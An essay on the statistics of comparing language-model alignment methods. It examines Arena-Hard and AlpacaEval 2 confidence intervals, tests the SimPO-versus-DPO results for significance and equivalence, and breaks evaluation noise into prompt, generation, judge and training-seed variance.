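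A gap of 0.02 points is slightly useful to someone who must choose between two checkpoints and knows nothing else about them. With a standard error of 0.17, and if all true gaps seemed equally likely beforehand, the higher-scoring checkpoint has about a 55% chance of also winning on an unlimited supply of similar questions, compared with 50% for one picked by coin toss.

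## What overlapping confidence intervals on Arena-Hard show

Arena-Hard's leaderboard gives a 95% confidence interval with every win rate, and LMSYS recommends using these intervals to decide which models the benchmark can distinguish. The quickest way is to see whether two intervals overlap. Meng and colleagues published intervals for all 40 checkpoints when they compared SimPO with other methods, so their results are a good test of this shortcut. They call SimPO's advantage consistent and significant, but they don't test any of the differences. In the appendix that contains the intervals, they say only that the figures are reasonable and show no outliers or instability.

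### How the interval is made

The calculation has four steps.

1. The judge compares the two responses to each of the 500 prompts once in each order. Each of the 1,000 judgments has one of five values: much better, better, about equal, worse or much worse.
2. The scoring code turns the judgments into wins and losses. "Better" counts as one win and "much better" as three, and losses work the same way. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.
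3. The code fits the Bradley-Terry model. If checkpoint $m$ and baseline model $b$ have fitted strengths $\beta_m$ and $\beta_b$, the reported win rate is $1/(1+e^{-(\beta_m-\beta_b)})$, as a percentage.
4. The code bootstraps the wins and losses 100 times, fitting the model again each time. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting win rates become the ends of the interval.

In an invented example, the judge finds a checkpoint much better than the baseline model 60 times, better 200 times, about equal 100 times, worse 340 times and much worse 300 times. The wins add up to $3 \times 60 + 200 + 50 = 430$ and the losses to $3 \times 300 + 340 + 50 = 1{,}290$, so the win rate is 430 out of 1,720, or 25%. Without the extra weight on strong preferences, it would be 31%.

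Neither this example nor Arena-Hard needs a Bradley-Terry model. Every Arena-Hard judgment compares a checkpoint with the baseline model, never with another checkpoint, so the results for one checkpoint don't affect the fitted win rate of any other. Each fitted win rate is just that checkpoint's weighted share of wins, although LMSYS described the fitted scores as more stable than plain win rates against the baseline.

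Giving extra weight to strong preferences can change the order of models with close scores. *Arena-Hard-Auto* also lists average judgments without that extra weight, on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. There, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o leads the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.668 to 0.666. In the leaderboard that Li and colleagues published, Claude leads by 79.3% to 79.2%. Both gaps are much smaller than the confidence intervals, which extend about two points to either side.

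The same leaderboard lists GPT-4-0314, the baseline model, at 50.0 with a zero-width interval. The interval has no width because the model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition in every round of the bootstrap, not because its performance was measured precisely.

The ends of the other intervals are somewhat noisy because, with 100 rounds, each end depends on the two or three most extreme results. A different set of random draws would typically change the width by about 10%. Claude 3 Opus has a win rate of 60.4% in both the LMSYS announcement and the later paper, but its interval runs from 57.1 to 62.8 in one and from 57.9 to 62.9 in the other.

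### Whether the bootstrap draws prompts or single judgments

Step 4 should resample prompts, because the benchmark sampled them independently. The paper by Li and colleagues describes the bootstrap in two ways. The main text describes resampling comparisons, meaning single judgments. An appendix describes, in general terms, resampling the dataset and recomputing every model's score on the same resample, which would keep both judgments on a prompt together.

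The scoring code draws judgments individually, but it stores a strong preference as three identical rows and draws each row separately. The bootstrap therefore treats one "much worse" verdict as three independent losses.

In the invented example, this procedure gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If the bootstrap kept the three copies of each strong preference together, the standard error would be 1.4 points. If it also drew whole prompts, and the judge always reached the same verdict in both orders, the standard error would be 2.0 points. The correct interval could therefore be up to about twice as wide as the reported one, depending on how often the judge reports a strong preference and how often its verdict changes with the order.

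The published intervals are consistent with this. For SimPO trained from the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, Meng and colleagues report a win rate of 33.8%, with an interval of about 1.95 points either side. If there were 1,000 independent judgments, each either a win or a loss, the interval would be 2.9 points either side. Ties also narrow an interval, but about half of the judgments would have to be ties to explain a reduction this large.

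Resampling groups of related data instead of single data points widened confidence intervals by very different amounts in two studies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses a Bradley-Terry model to rank language models by the quality of their research proposals. Its 1,200 comparisons come in 200 groups of six, and the comparisons in each group share the same literature and four proposals. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, and the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 rounds. The effect was much larger in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), where a language model played 500 survey respondents. Many respondents shared a prompt and gave almost identical answers, and resampling prompts instead of respondents made the median interval 2.27 times as wide.

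Anyone who has the individual judgments can easily resample by prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) does this for a judge that scores four similar responses to each prompt. When only the overall rate is available, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates the interval as if there were one observation per prompt, which in one case meant using 52 observations instead of 670. This method would give SimPO's 33.8% win rate an interval of about ±4.1 points. That is probably too wide, since two judgments per prompt contain a little more information than one.

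### Two rules about overlap

Suppose two win rates have independent errors and the same standard error $s$. Each 95% interval extends $1.96s$ to either side, so the intervals stop overlapping once the gap exceeds $3.92s$. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{s^2+s^2} = 1.41s$, so the gap becomes significant at $1.96 \times 1.41s = 2.77s$. Any gap between $2.77s$ and $3.92s$ is statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

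The range of gaps that are significant even though the intervals overlap is wider when both checkpoints answer the same prompts and their scores are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, which Wang's rule of thumb suggests, the standard error of the gap is $s$. A gap of $1.96s$ is then significant, which is half the gap at which the intervals stop overlapping.

Overlap therefore doesn't mean "no difference", though people often read it that way. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes several informal polls that asked scientists which of three pairs of bars with error bars were statistically equivalent. A large majority wrongly included a pair whose difference was significant even though its error bars overlapped.

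Requiring 95% intervals not to overlap is much stricter than the usual significance test. If two checkpoints were equally good, their intervals would fail to overlap only 0.6% of the time, whereas the usual test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. *Contrasting Diversity Values* confirmed this with simulated ecological data, in which 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of 10,000 comparisons. The intervals had to be narrowed to about 84% to match a test at the 5% level. Arena-Hard could print 84% intervals to help readers compare models by eye, but they would suit only pairs with similar standard errors and independent scores.

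Intervals that don't overlap are more informative. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the p-value for the difference between the scores must be below 0.05, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* explains for household health surveys. This holds for any correlation between the scores, because the standard error of their difference can't exceed the sum of their separate standard errors.

The guarantee holds only if the intervals have the right width, however, and Arena-Hard's are probably too narrow. If the true standard errors are twice the reported ones, two checkpoints with independent scores whose printed intervals barely separate differ by only 1.4 standard errors of the difference, for a p-value of about 0.17. Li and colleagues report a separability of 87.4% for Arena-Hard, meaning that the intervals don't overlap for 87.4% of model pairs. Requiring no overlap is too strict a test, which partly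 offsets the error from overly narrow intervals, but the size of the offset can't be determined without the individual judgments.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, but overlap is still an objection to declaring the higher score the winner. Intervals overlap at any gap from zero up to $3.92s$, and chance could easily produce many of those gaps. When two intervals overlap, the only way to find out whether the gap is significant is to calculate its standard error.

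### Worked cases from the SimPO results

Meng and colleagues applied each method to four starting models, the "Base" and "Instruct" versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The Base versions had only supervised fine-tuning before the preference training, while the models' developers had already tuned the Instruct versions to follow instructions.

The standard error of a win rate is roughly the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92. What Miller calls the z-score, $z$, is the gap between two independent win rates divided by the gap's standard error, $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$. The gap is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

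On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO scored 33.8% (32.0 to 35.9) and DPO scored 32.6% (30.3 to 34.8). The interval widths of 3.9 and 4.5 points correspond to standard errors of 0.99 and 1.15, so the gap of 1.2 points has a standard error of 1.52. This gives a $z$ of 0.8 and a p-value of 0.43. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.8 to +4.2 points, so we can't tell from these results which checkpoint is better.

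The intervals also overlap for two checkpoints trained from Mistral-Instruct. ORPO scored 20.8% (19.1 to 22.5). RRHF, an older method that trains a model to rank responses by their average log probability, scored 18.1% (16.4 to 19.5). The standard errors are 0.87 and 0.79, so the 2.7-point gap has a standard error of 1.17. This time $z$ is 2.3 and the p-value is 0.02, so someone judging by overlap would dismiss a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level.

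That result would be stronger evidence if ORPO and RRHF were the only methods compared. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two of those pairs would on average have a p-value below 0.05.

SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Base is much clearer. SimPO scored 23.4% (21.6 to 25.4) and DPO scored 15.9% (14.1 to 18.1). The gap is 7.5 points with a standard error of 1.41, so $z$ is 5.3. Prompt sampling alone would almost never produce a gap this large between equally good checkpoints.

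The table below adds three comparisons. CPO, the only new method in it, resembles DPO but omits the frozen copy of the starting model and adds a supervised loss. The last column doubles every standard error, in case the published intervals are only half as wide as they should be.

| Starting model | Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap | Intervals overlap | $z$ | $z$ with doubled standard errors |
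|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | SimPO over DPO | 1.2 | 1.52 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | CPO over SimPO | 1.6 | 1.46 | Yes | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | ORPO over RRHF | 2.7 | 1.17 | Yes | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO over DPO | 4.7 | 1.22 | No | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | SimPO over DPO | 7.5 | 1.41 | No | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-Base | SimPO over DPO | 6.2 | 0.94 | No | 6.6 | 3.3 |

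The published intervals show that SimPO significantly outperforms DPO on three of the four starting models. The claim that it "consistently and significantly outperforms existing preference optimization methods" is too strong for Arena-Hard, because its lead on Llama-3-Instruct is well within the error and CPO scored higher on Mistral-Instruct. CPO's lead isn't significant either, so the results don't show that CPO is better than SimPO.

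When the standard errors are doubled, SimPO's lead over DPO is still significant on both Base models, falls just short of significance on Mistral-Instruct, and remains far from significant on Llama-3-Instruct. ORPO's lead over RRHF is no longer significant.

These calculations assume that the errors of the two win rates are independent, which they aren't, because every checkpoint answered the same 500 prompts. If the correlation were 0.5, pairing would divide the standard error of each difference by about 1.4, which would offset part of the doubling. Even then, SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct would have a $z$ of only 1.1 with the published intervals.

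Readers can't calculate the correlation from the published scores and intervals, but they could from the individual judgments. *Arena-Hard-Auto* catalogues these judgments for 72 models on all 500 prompts, so a test that accounts for the correlation is feasible on this benchmark. Researchers who compare alignment methods could publish the same data for their own checkpoints. A file with two judgments for each of 500 prompts is small, and it would let readers test any pair of models.

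A confidence interval also doesn't account for clerical mistakes. Meng and colleagues report an Arena-Hard win rate of 5.8% for CPO on Llama-3-Base in their main results, but 11.6% in the appendix, with an interval from 10.4% to 13.2%. Several AlpacaEval 2 scores for the same starting model are listed under one method in the main results and another in the appendix, so someone probably mixed up the rows. The scores in the table above are the same in both places.

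### The two win rates of AlpacaEval 2

For AlpacaEval 2, the same appendix gives a "standard deviation" for each raw win rate, about 1.4 points for the stronger checkpoints. This must be the standard error. The judge's preferences on individual prompts range from 0 to 100, and a standard error of 1.4 points over 805 prompts implies that those preferences have a standard deviation of about $1.4 \times \sqrt{805} \approx 40$ points.

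On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's raw win rate was 40.5% and DPO's was 37.9%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the 2.6-point gap has a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives $z = 1.3$ and $p = 0.19$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison would raise $z$ to about 1.9, just below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The length-controlled win rates were 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO, a larger gap of 4.4 points. The appendix gives no standard errors for length-controlled win rates. The standard error of 2.0 is for the gap in raw win rates, so the $z$ of 2.2 obtained by dividing 4.4 by it does not show that the length-controlled gap is significant.

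The two standard errors differ because the two win rates are estimated differently. A raw win rate is the average of the judge's 805 preferences, so its standard error depends only on how much those preferences vary. The regression that Dubois and colleagues use for length-controlled win rates can reduce the standard error by removing the variation that comes from response length. It can also increase the standard error, because it has to estimate the size of the length effect. If nearly all of a checkpoint's responses are longer than the baseline model's, or nearly all are shorter, the data contain little information about what the win rate would be at equal length.

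Length control raised SimPO's win rate by 4.2 points and DPO's by 2.4, which widened SimPO's lead by 1.8 points even though their responses had similar average lengths (1,825 characters for SimPO and 1,883 for DPO). This can happen because the regression estimates a separate length effect for each checkpoint. The extra 1.8 points therefore depend on two estimated effects, and nobody has published the error of either.

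Dividing the standard deviation of the regression's 805 predictions by $\sqrt{805}$ would not give the right standard error either. All the predictions for a checkpoint rely on the same few estimated coefficients, so an error in one coefficient shifts them all. It would be better to bootstrap whole prompts, refitting both regressions and recording the gap on each draw. This would account for the pairing, because each draw uses the same prompts for both checkpoints.

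Without those data, we can still calculate how precise the scores would have to be for a gap of 4.4 points to be significant. The standard error of the gap would have to be below 2.24, or below 1.59 for each checkpoint if their errors are independent. The 1.59 limit is 13% higher than the standard error of the raw win rates. SimPO's length-controlled lead would probably be significant, especially in a paired test, but the published figures don't establish that.

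### How to show that two checkpoints are about equally good

A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two checkpoints are equal. Treating a confidence interval that includes zero as evidence of no effect is a common misreading, according to *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*. For SimPO and DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the 95% interval for the Arena-Hard gap includes both zero and a SimPO lead of four points. If Arena-Hard had only 20 prompts, the intervals would be so wide that almost any two models would appear equal by this reasoning.

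Researchers can use an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. Before looking at the results, they choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. They then test whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction, usually with two one-sided tests at the 5% level, both of which must succeed. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

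For the difference between SimPO and DPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the 90% interval is $1.2 \pm 1.645 \times 1.52$, or −1.3 to +3.7 points. With a margin of two points, the equivalence test fails because the upper end of the interval is outside the margin. The data therefore show neither that the checkpoints differ nor that they are equivalent to within two points. They would support equivalence with a five-point margin, but few researchers who present a one-point gain as progress would accept that a five-point gap doesn't matter.

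The margin has to be based on how the model will be used, not on the data, because someone who sets it after seeing the interval can always choose one wide enough to contain it. A developer who would switch methods for a two-point improvement should choose a margin of less than two points. If a paper presents a one-point gain as an improvement, a margin of one point or more would be inconsistent, since it would classify that gain as negligible.

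Even an exact tie may fail a test of equivalence to within two points. When Meng and colleagues retrained their Llama-3-Instruct checkpoints on preference data labelled by a better reward model, SimPO and DPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5% on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. They reported no standard errors for these runs, but if each was again about 1.4 points, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to +3.3, or from −2.3 to +2.3 if the two models' scores on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5.

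Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO. A developer who cares about these savings may only need to know that SimPO isn't much worse than DPO, which is a weaker claim than superiority or equivalence. This calls for a non-inferiority test, the half of the equivalence test that checks for a large deficit. On Arena-Hard, the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference is −1.3 points, so the published figures rule out, at the 5% level, that the SimPO checkpoint is more than two points worse than the DPO checkpoint. This conclusion is fragile because, if the two judgments on each prompt always agree, the standard errors should be 1.4 times as large. The lower end would then fall to −2.3 and the test would fail.

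Showing that two checkpoints are equivalent to within one or two points takes many more prompts than Arena-Hard's 500. If the checkpoints are equal, an equivalence test has 80% power only when the margin is at least 2.9 standard errors. With the standard error of 1.52 from the comparison above, that is 4.4 points on 500 prompts. A margin of two points would take about 2,500 prompts, and a margin of one point about 9,900.

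## Noise that the reported interval leaves out

Arena-Hard computes its confidence intervals from a single set of responses and judgments. The bootstrap resamples those saved judgments, so it estimates how much a win rate would vary with other prompts. It doesn't estimate how much the win rate would change on the same prompts if the checkpoint answered them again, the judge graded the same answers again, or the researchers trained the model again.

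Generation and judge noise do contribute to the interval. Each saved judgment depends partly on which answer the checkpoint happened to produce and which verdict the judge happened to give, so scores vary more from prompt to prompt and the interval widens. If this noise is independent across prompts, the interval is wide enough to allow for it. But the interval's width doesn't show how much of the noise researchers could remove by repeating the answers or the judgments.

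Training noise is different because a lucky seed can raise a checkpoint's scores on all prompts at once. Every bootstrap round uses the same checkpoint, so the interval doesn't include this variation.

### Four sources of variance

Suppose researchers train each of two methods $R$ times. Every checkpoint answers the same $n$ prompts $K$ times, and the judge grades each answer $J$ times. If the sources of noise are independent, the variance of the gap between the methods' average scores is approximately

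$$\text{Var(gap)} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{generation}}}{nRK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{nRKJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{R}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ refers to the difference between the two methods. The prompt component is the variation in their true difference from one prompt to another. The generation component comes from different answers to the same prompt, and the judge component from different grades for the same answer. The training component is the variance between runs of the first method plus the variance between runs of the second. (A new seed can also change which prompts a checkpoint handles well. The formula leaves this out, but more prompts and more runs both reduce it.)

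The table shows which kinds of repetition reduce each component.

| Source of noise | More prompts | More answers per prompt | More judgments per answer | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Generation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training | No | No | No | Yes |

In an invented example, method A leads method B by 3 points of win rate on 10,000 prompts. The researchers trained each method once and collected one answer per prompt and one judgment per answer. The variance, in squared percentage points, is 400 from prompts, 900 from generation and 300 from the judge, for a total of 1,600. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.16, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.4 points. The reported 95% interval would run from 2.2 to 3.8 points, which would make the lead look certain.

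Suppose that each method's win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between training seeds. Training then adds $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to the variance, fifty times as much as the other terms together. The full standard error is $\sqrt{8.16} \approx 2.86$ points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to +8.6. If the methods were equally good, a gap of at least 3 points in either direction would occur about 29% of the time.

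Either adding another 10,000 prompts or collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one would only reduce the standard error to 2.84. Training six models with each method would reduce it to about 1.2. The original interval is correct for the difference between the two checkpoints, but it is far too narrow for a claim about the two methods.

### When the model answers again

Wang measured how much of the noise in benchmark scores comes from generation. He separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model's different answers to the same question. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is model A's score on question $x$ with random seed $\epsilon$ for the answer, the variances add up:

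$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variance, across questions, of the model's average score on each question. The second is the variance of its score on a fixed question, averaged over questions.

Suppose a test has two equally common kinds of question. Model A answers the first kind correctly 90% of the time and the second kind 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The data variance is the variance of its two average scores, 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.04. The prediction variance is the average of $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.5 \times 0.5$, which is 0.17. The total is 0.21, the usual variance for a model that is right 70% of the time.

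Suppose that model B is correct 80% of the time on one kind of question and 40% on the other, and that model A is 10 percentage points ahead on both. Their true difference is the same on every question, so a paired comparison has no data noise. Each model's answers still vary, and the prediction variance of the difference is $0.17 + 0.20 = 0.37$. In this case, researchers could remove all of the noise by collecting enough answers to each question.

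Real models are less extreme, but Wang found that they often resemble this example. He compared all pairs of models, using what he calls the all-pairs paired method. Where he had several answers per question, he split the variance of each pair's difference into data noise and prediction noise. Prediction noise was usually larger, because the same questions tend to be difficult for similar models.

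On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model. The standard error from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise, so its variance was about four times as large. At that ratio, averaging ten answers per problem would cut the total standard error by almost half. Getting the same reduction by adding problems would require almost four times as many problems.

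Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. With one answer per problem, a paired test gave a $z$ of 1.7, which is not significant. When he averaged each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints, $z$ rose to 3.5. Prediction noise was about six times data noise, so he calculated that averaging 36 answers per problem would shrink the standard error to about a quarter of its size. On HumanEval, the smallest significant gap was about 8 percentage points with a paired test alone and between 2 and 4 with a paired test and averaging.

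These results are all about accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Wang notes that nobody has yet tested whether the patterns hold for other kinds of evaluation, such as win rates.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with sampling on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, while in sampling it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each model produced 16 complete sets of sampled responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard.

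| Model | Benchmark | Greedy (%) | Average of 16 sampled runs (%) | Standard deviation between runs | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 2.51 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 23.5 | 18.4 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 23.7 | 16.1 | 0.87 | 3.1 |

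The prompts and weights stayed the same, so the spread between runs comes from the new answers and new judgments. If two equally good checkpoints each varied as much as Llama-3-8B-Instruct does on AlpacaEval 2, the gap between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The two scores would differ by at least one point about 40% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that generation and judge noise are also large compared with prompt noise on AlpacaEval 2. A raw win rate of 29% on 805 prompts has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, and by Wang's rule of thumb the gap between two such win rates has about the same standard error. If new answers and judgments alone contribute a standard error of 1.2 points, they account for more than half of the variance. The calculation treats a length-controlled win rate as a raw one, so it is only a loose check on Wang's finding.

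Qwen2's standard deviation of 2.51 on AlpacaEval 2 is surprisingly large. If the model's answers varied independently from prompt to prompt, a raw win rate of 19% would have a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points between runs. Something else must have added variation, perhaps the length regression amplifying small changes or some condition affecting a whole run at once.

The choice of decoding method can also shift scores systematically. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 leads Llama-3 by 0.2 points with greedy decoding, but Llama-3 leads by 2.3 points with sampling. More repetitions wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the two settings measure different things. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it produces only one of the many answers that users would see from a model deployed with sampling.

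Generation noise may be smaller for the checkpoints that papers on alignment methods compare. Song and colleagues also tested the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, SimPO and other methods. After preference training, the standard deviation between runs fell on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.

### When the judge grades again

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, report that an MT-Bench judge gave the same model a 5 on one occasion and a 4 on another for the same question. (The first author is not the Wang of the noise study.) The judge found a fault in the answer both times but explained it differently. The researchers say they saw such differences frequently. They don't say whether the model wrote a new answer before the second grading, so the example may combine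 generation noise with judge noise.

An MT-Bench score averages 160 grades, so a one-point change in one grade moves it by about 0.006. Suppose the judge's grade for any fixed answer has a standard deviation of 0.5, as it would if the judge were equally likely to give a 4 or a 5. If the same answers were graded repeatedly, one checkpoint's score would then have a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{160} \approx 0.04$, and the gap between two checkpoints would have one of about 0.056. Regrading alone could therefore produce or reverse a gap of 0.02.

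Researchers can reduce this noise cheaply by averaging several judgments of each answer. With four judgments per answer, the standard deviation of the gap in this example would fall from 0.056 to 0.028. Averaging doesn't reduce a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers, because it would affect every judgment.

The same paper shows how repeated evaluation can give a false impression of precision. Its method, SimUAPO, adds to SimPO a learned reference point that should fall between the rewards of winning and losing responses. Wang and colleagues evaluated SimPO and SimUAPO, both starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, three times each on AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rates were 31.84% for SimPO (standard deviation 0.13 points) and 32.26% for SimUAPO (standard deviation 0.02 points).

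All three evaluations used the same 805 prompts, so these repetitions don't capture the noise from prompt sampling. By Wang's rule of thumb, that noise alone could give the gap a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly four times the lead of 0.42 points. The lead would be more than five standard errors only if the repetitions captured all the noise. The paper presents the low standard deviations as evidence that its method is stable, but they show only that the evaluation is repeatable, not whether another training run would give the same result.

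### When the model is trained again

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks trying to improve accuracy, including by building several new datasets, before they measured how much it varied between otherwise identical runs. To measure this, they trained one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times and changed only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights.

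The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a fixed set of 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe measured in the same study. The runs used greedy decoding, so the differences can't come from random sampling of answers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, apparently by comparing the 7.7-point range with the 3.4. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error from sampling questions is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times as large. But a standard deviation based on three runs is very imprecise, and the 95% interval for this one is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

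The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others, so part of the seed noise may reflect formatting more than reasoning ability. Other measures barely changed, and all three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time. The results show that a seed can affect accuracy after supervised fine-tuning more than the changes researchers are trying to test, but they don't measure how much win rates vary after DPO or SimPO.

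Changing the random seed can even reverse an effect. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak in a group conversation. To test whether the content of the model's written reasoning influenced its decision, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced all of it with neutral filler text. If the filler changed more decisions than the cut did, the first half of the reasoning must have had some influence. They measured dependence as the difference between the two rates of changed decisions.

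Three training runs of the model with a reward for correct decisions produced dependence scores of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each score differed significantly from zero when tested across conversations (p = 0.02, p = 0.0015 and p < 0.000001). A paper based on the second run alone would have reported strong evidence for the opposite of what the other two runs showed.

Mendi and Bent also trained three models with an extra reward for depending on the reasoning. These scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Depending on which run of each objective one compares, the extra reward appears to raise dependence by as much as 0.18 or lower it by as much as 0.05. The averages for the two objectives differ by 0.056, which is about one standard error. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers comparing objectives should treat the training run, not the test example, as the unit of analysis. The same reasoning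 applies to win rates and accuracies, although their study measured neither.

Lee and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on win rates in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. They tested whether choosing the most informative pairs, called active selection, works better than choosing pairs at random. They trained every combination with three seeds and measured the win rate against the starting checkpoint.

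With judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.1 to 5.2 points. The table shows five of the comparisons. The ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, and the last column is the gap divided by its standard error, calculated from those figures. With three runs on each side, this ratio must be about 2.8 or more for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

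| Task and model | Judge | Random selection (%) | Active selection (%) | Gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
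| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The 18.7-point gap in the first row is far larger than the spread between seeds, so a single run of each strategy would almost certainly have found it. Seed noise is therefore no reason to dismiss every result from one run. But the strength of the evidence depends on how much the runs vary as well as on the size of the gap. The 7.0-point gap for Llama-3.2-3B is larger than the 5.7-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B, yet it is much weaker evidence because the Llama runs vary more.

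Some configurations were far less stable. When DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, was the judge, Llama-3.2-3B with random selection had an average win rate of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Oh and colleagues attribute such spreads to individual runs that collapsed. Averages and standard deviations describe this kind of noise poorly, because most runs may agree closely while one fails completely. A researcher who trains only once may miss the failure or may get only the failed run.

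### Whether repeated training is too expensive

Few researchers can afford to train every model many times. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say they could not afford even the 11 or so seeds per configuration needed to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40.

For 80% power, and ignoring all other noise, the number of runs needed for each method is

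$$R = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times \sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation between one method's runs and $\delta$ is the true difference between the methods. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, detecting a three-point difference takes 7 runs per method, and detecting a one-point difference takes 63. Wang and colleagues report that DPO takes about five hours on Llama-3-8B, with eight A100 GPUs available for their experiments. At that speed, 126 runs would take 26 days. Few researchers would spend that much to establish a one-point improvement, but the cost doesn't make a single run any more informative. It means that they can't afford to find out whether the improvement is real.

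Repeating each training run a few times is often feasible. Wang and colleagues report about 5.0 hours for DPO and 5.3 for SimPO on Llama-3-8B, so three runs of each would take about 31 hours. Tuning often takes longer than this. The SimPO settings they list include three values of $\beta$, five reward margins and four learning rates, which would take 60 runs to test in every combination. Using some of that time for runs with new seeds would make the final comparison more informative. At least one comparison, of 20 DPO variants, used five seeds for each.

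Researchers can also estimate seed noise without training each method many times. In a comparison of eight methods, they could train each one twice and pool the eight differences between paired runs. If all the methods are about equally noisy, the 95% interval for their common standard deviation would run from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate. With one method trained three times, as in the Greek study, it runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. But pooling would hide an unusually unstable method, so readers should also see the individual scores.

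Averaging the last few checkpoints of a run, as Wang did on SWE-bench Verified, takes even less compute. It reduces generation noise and some of the fluctuation late in training. But the checkpoints all share the same seed and data order, so their agreement doesn't show that another run would give the same result.

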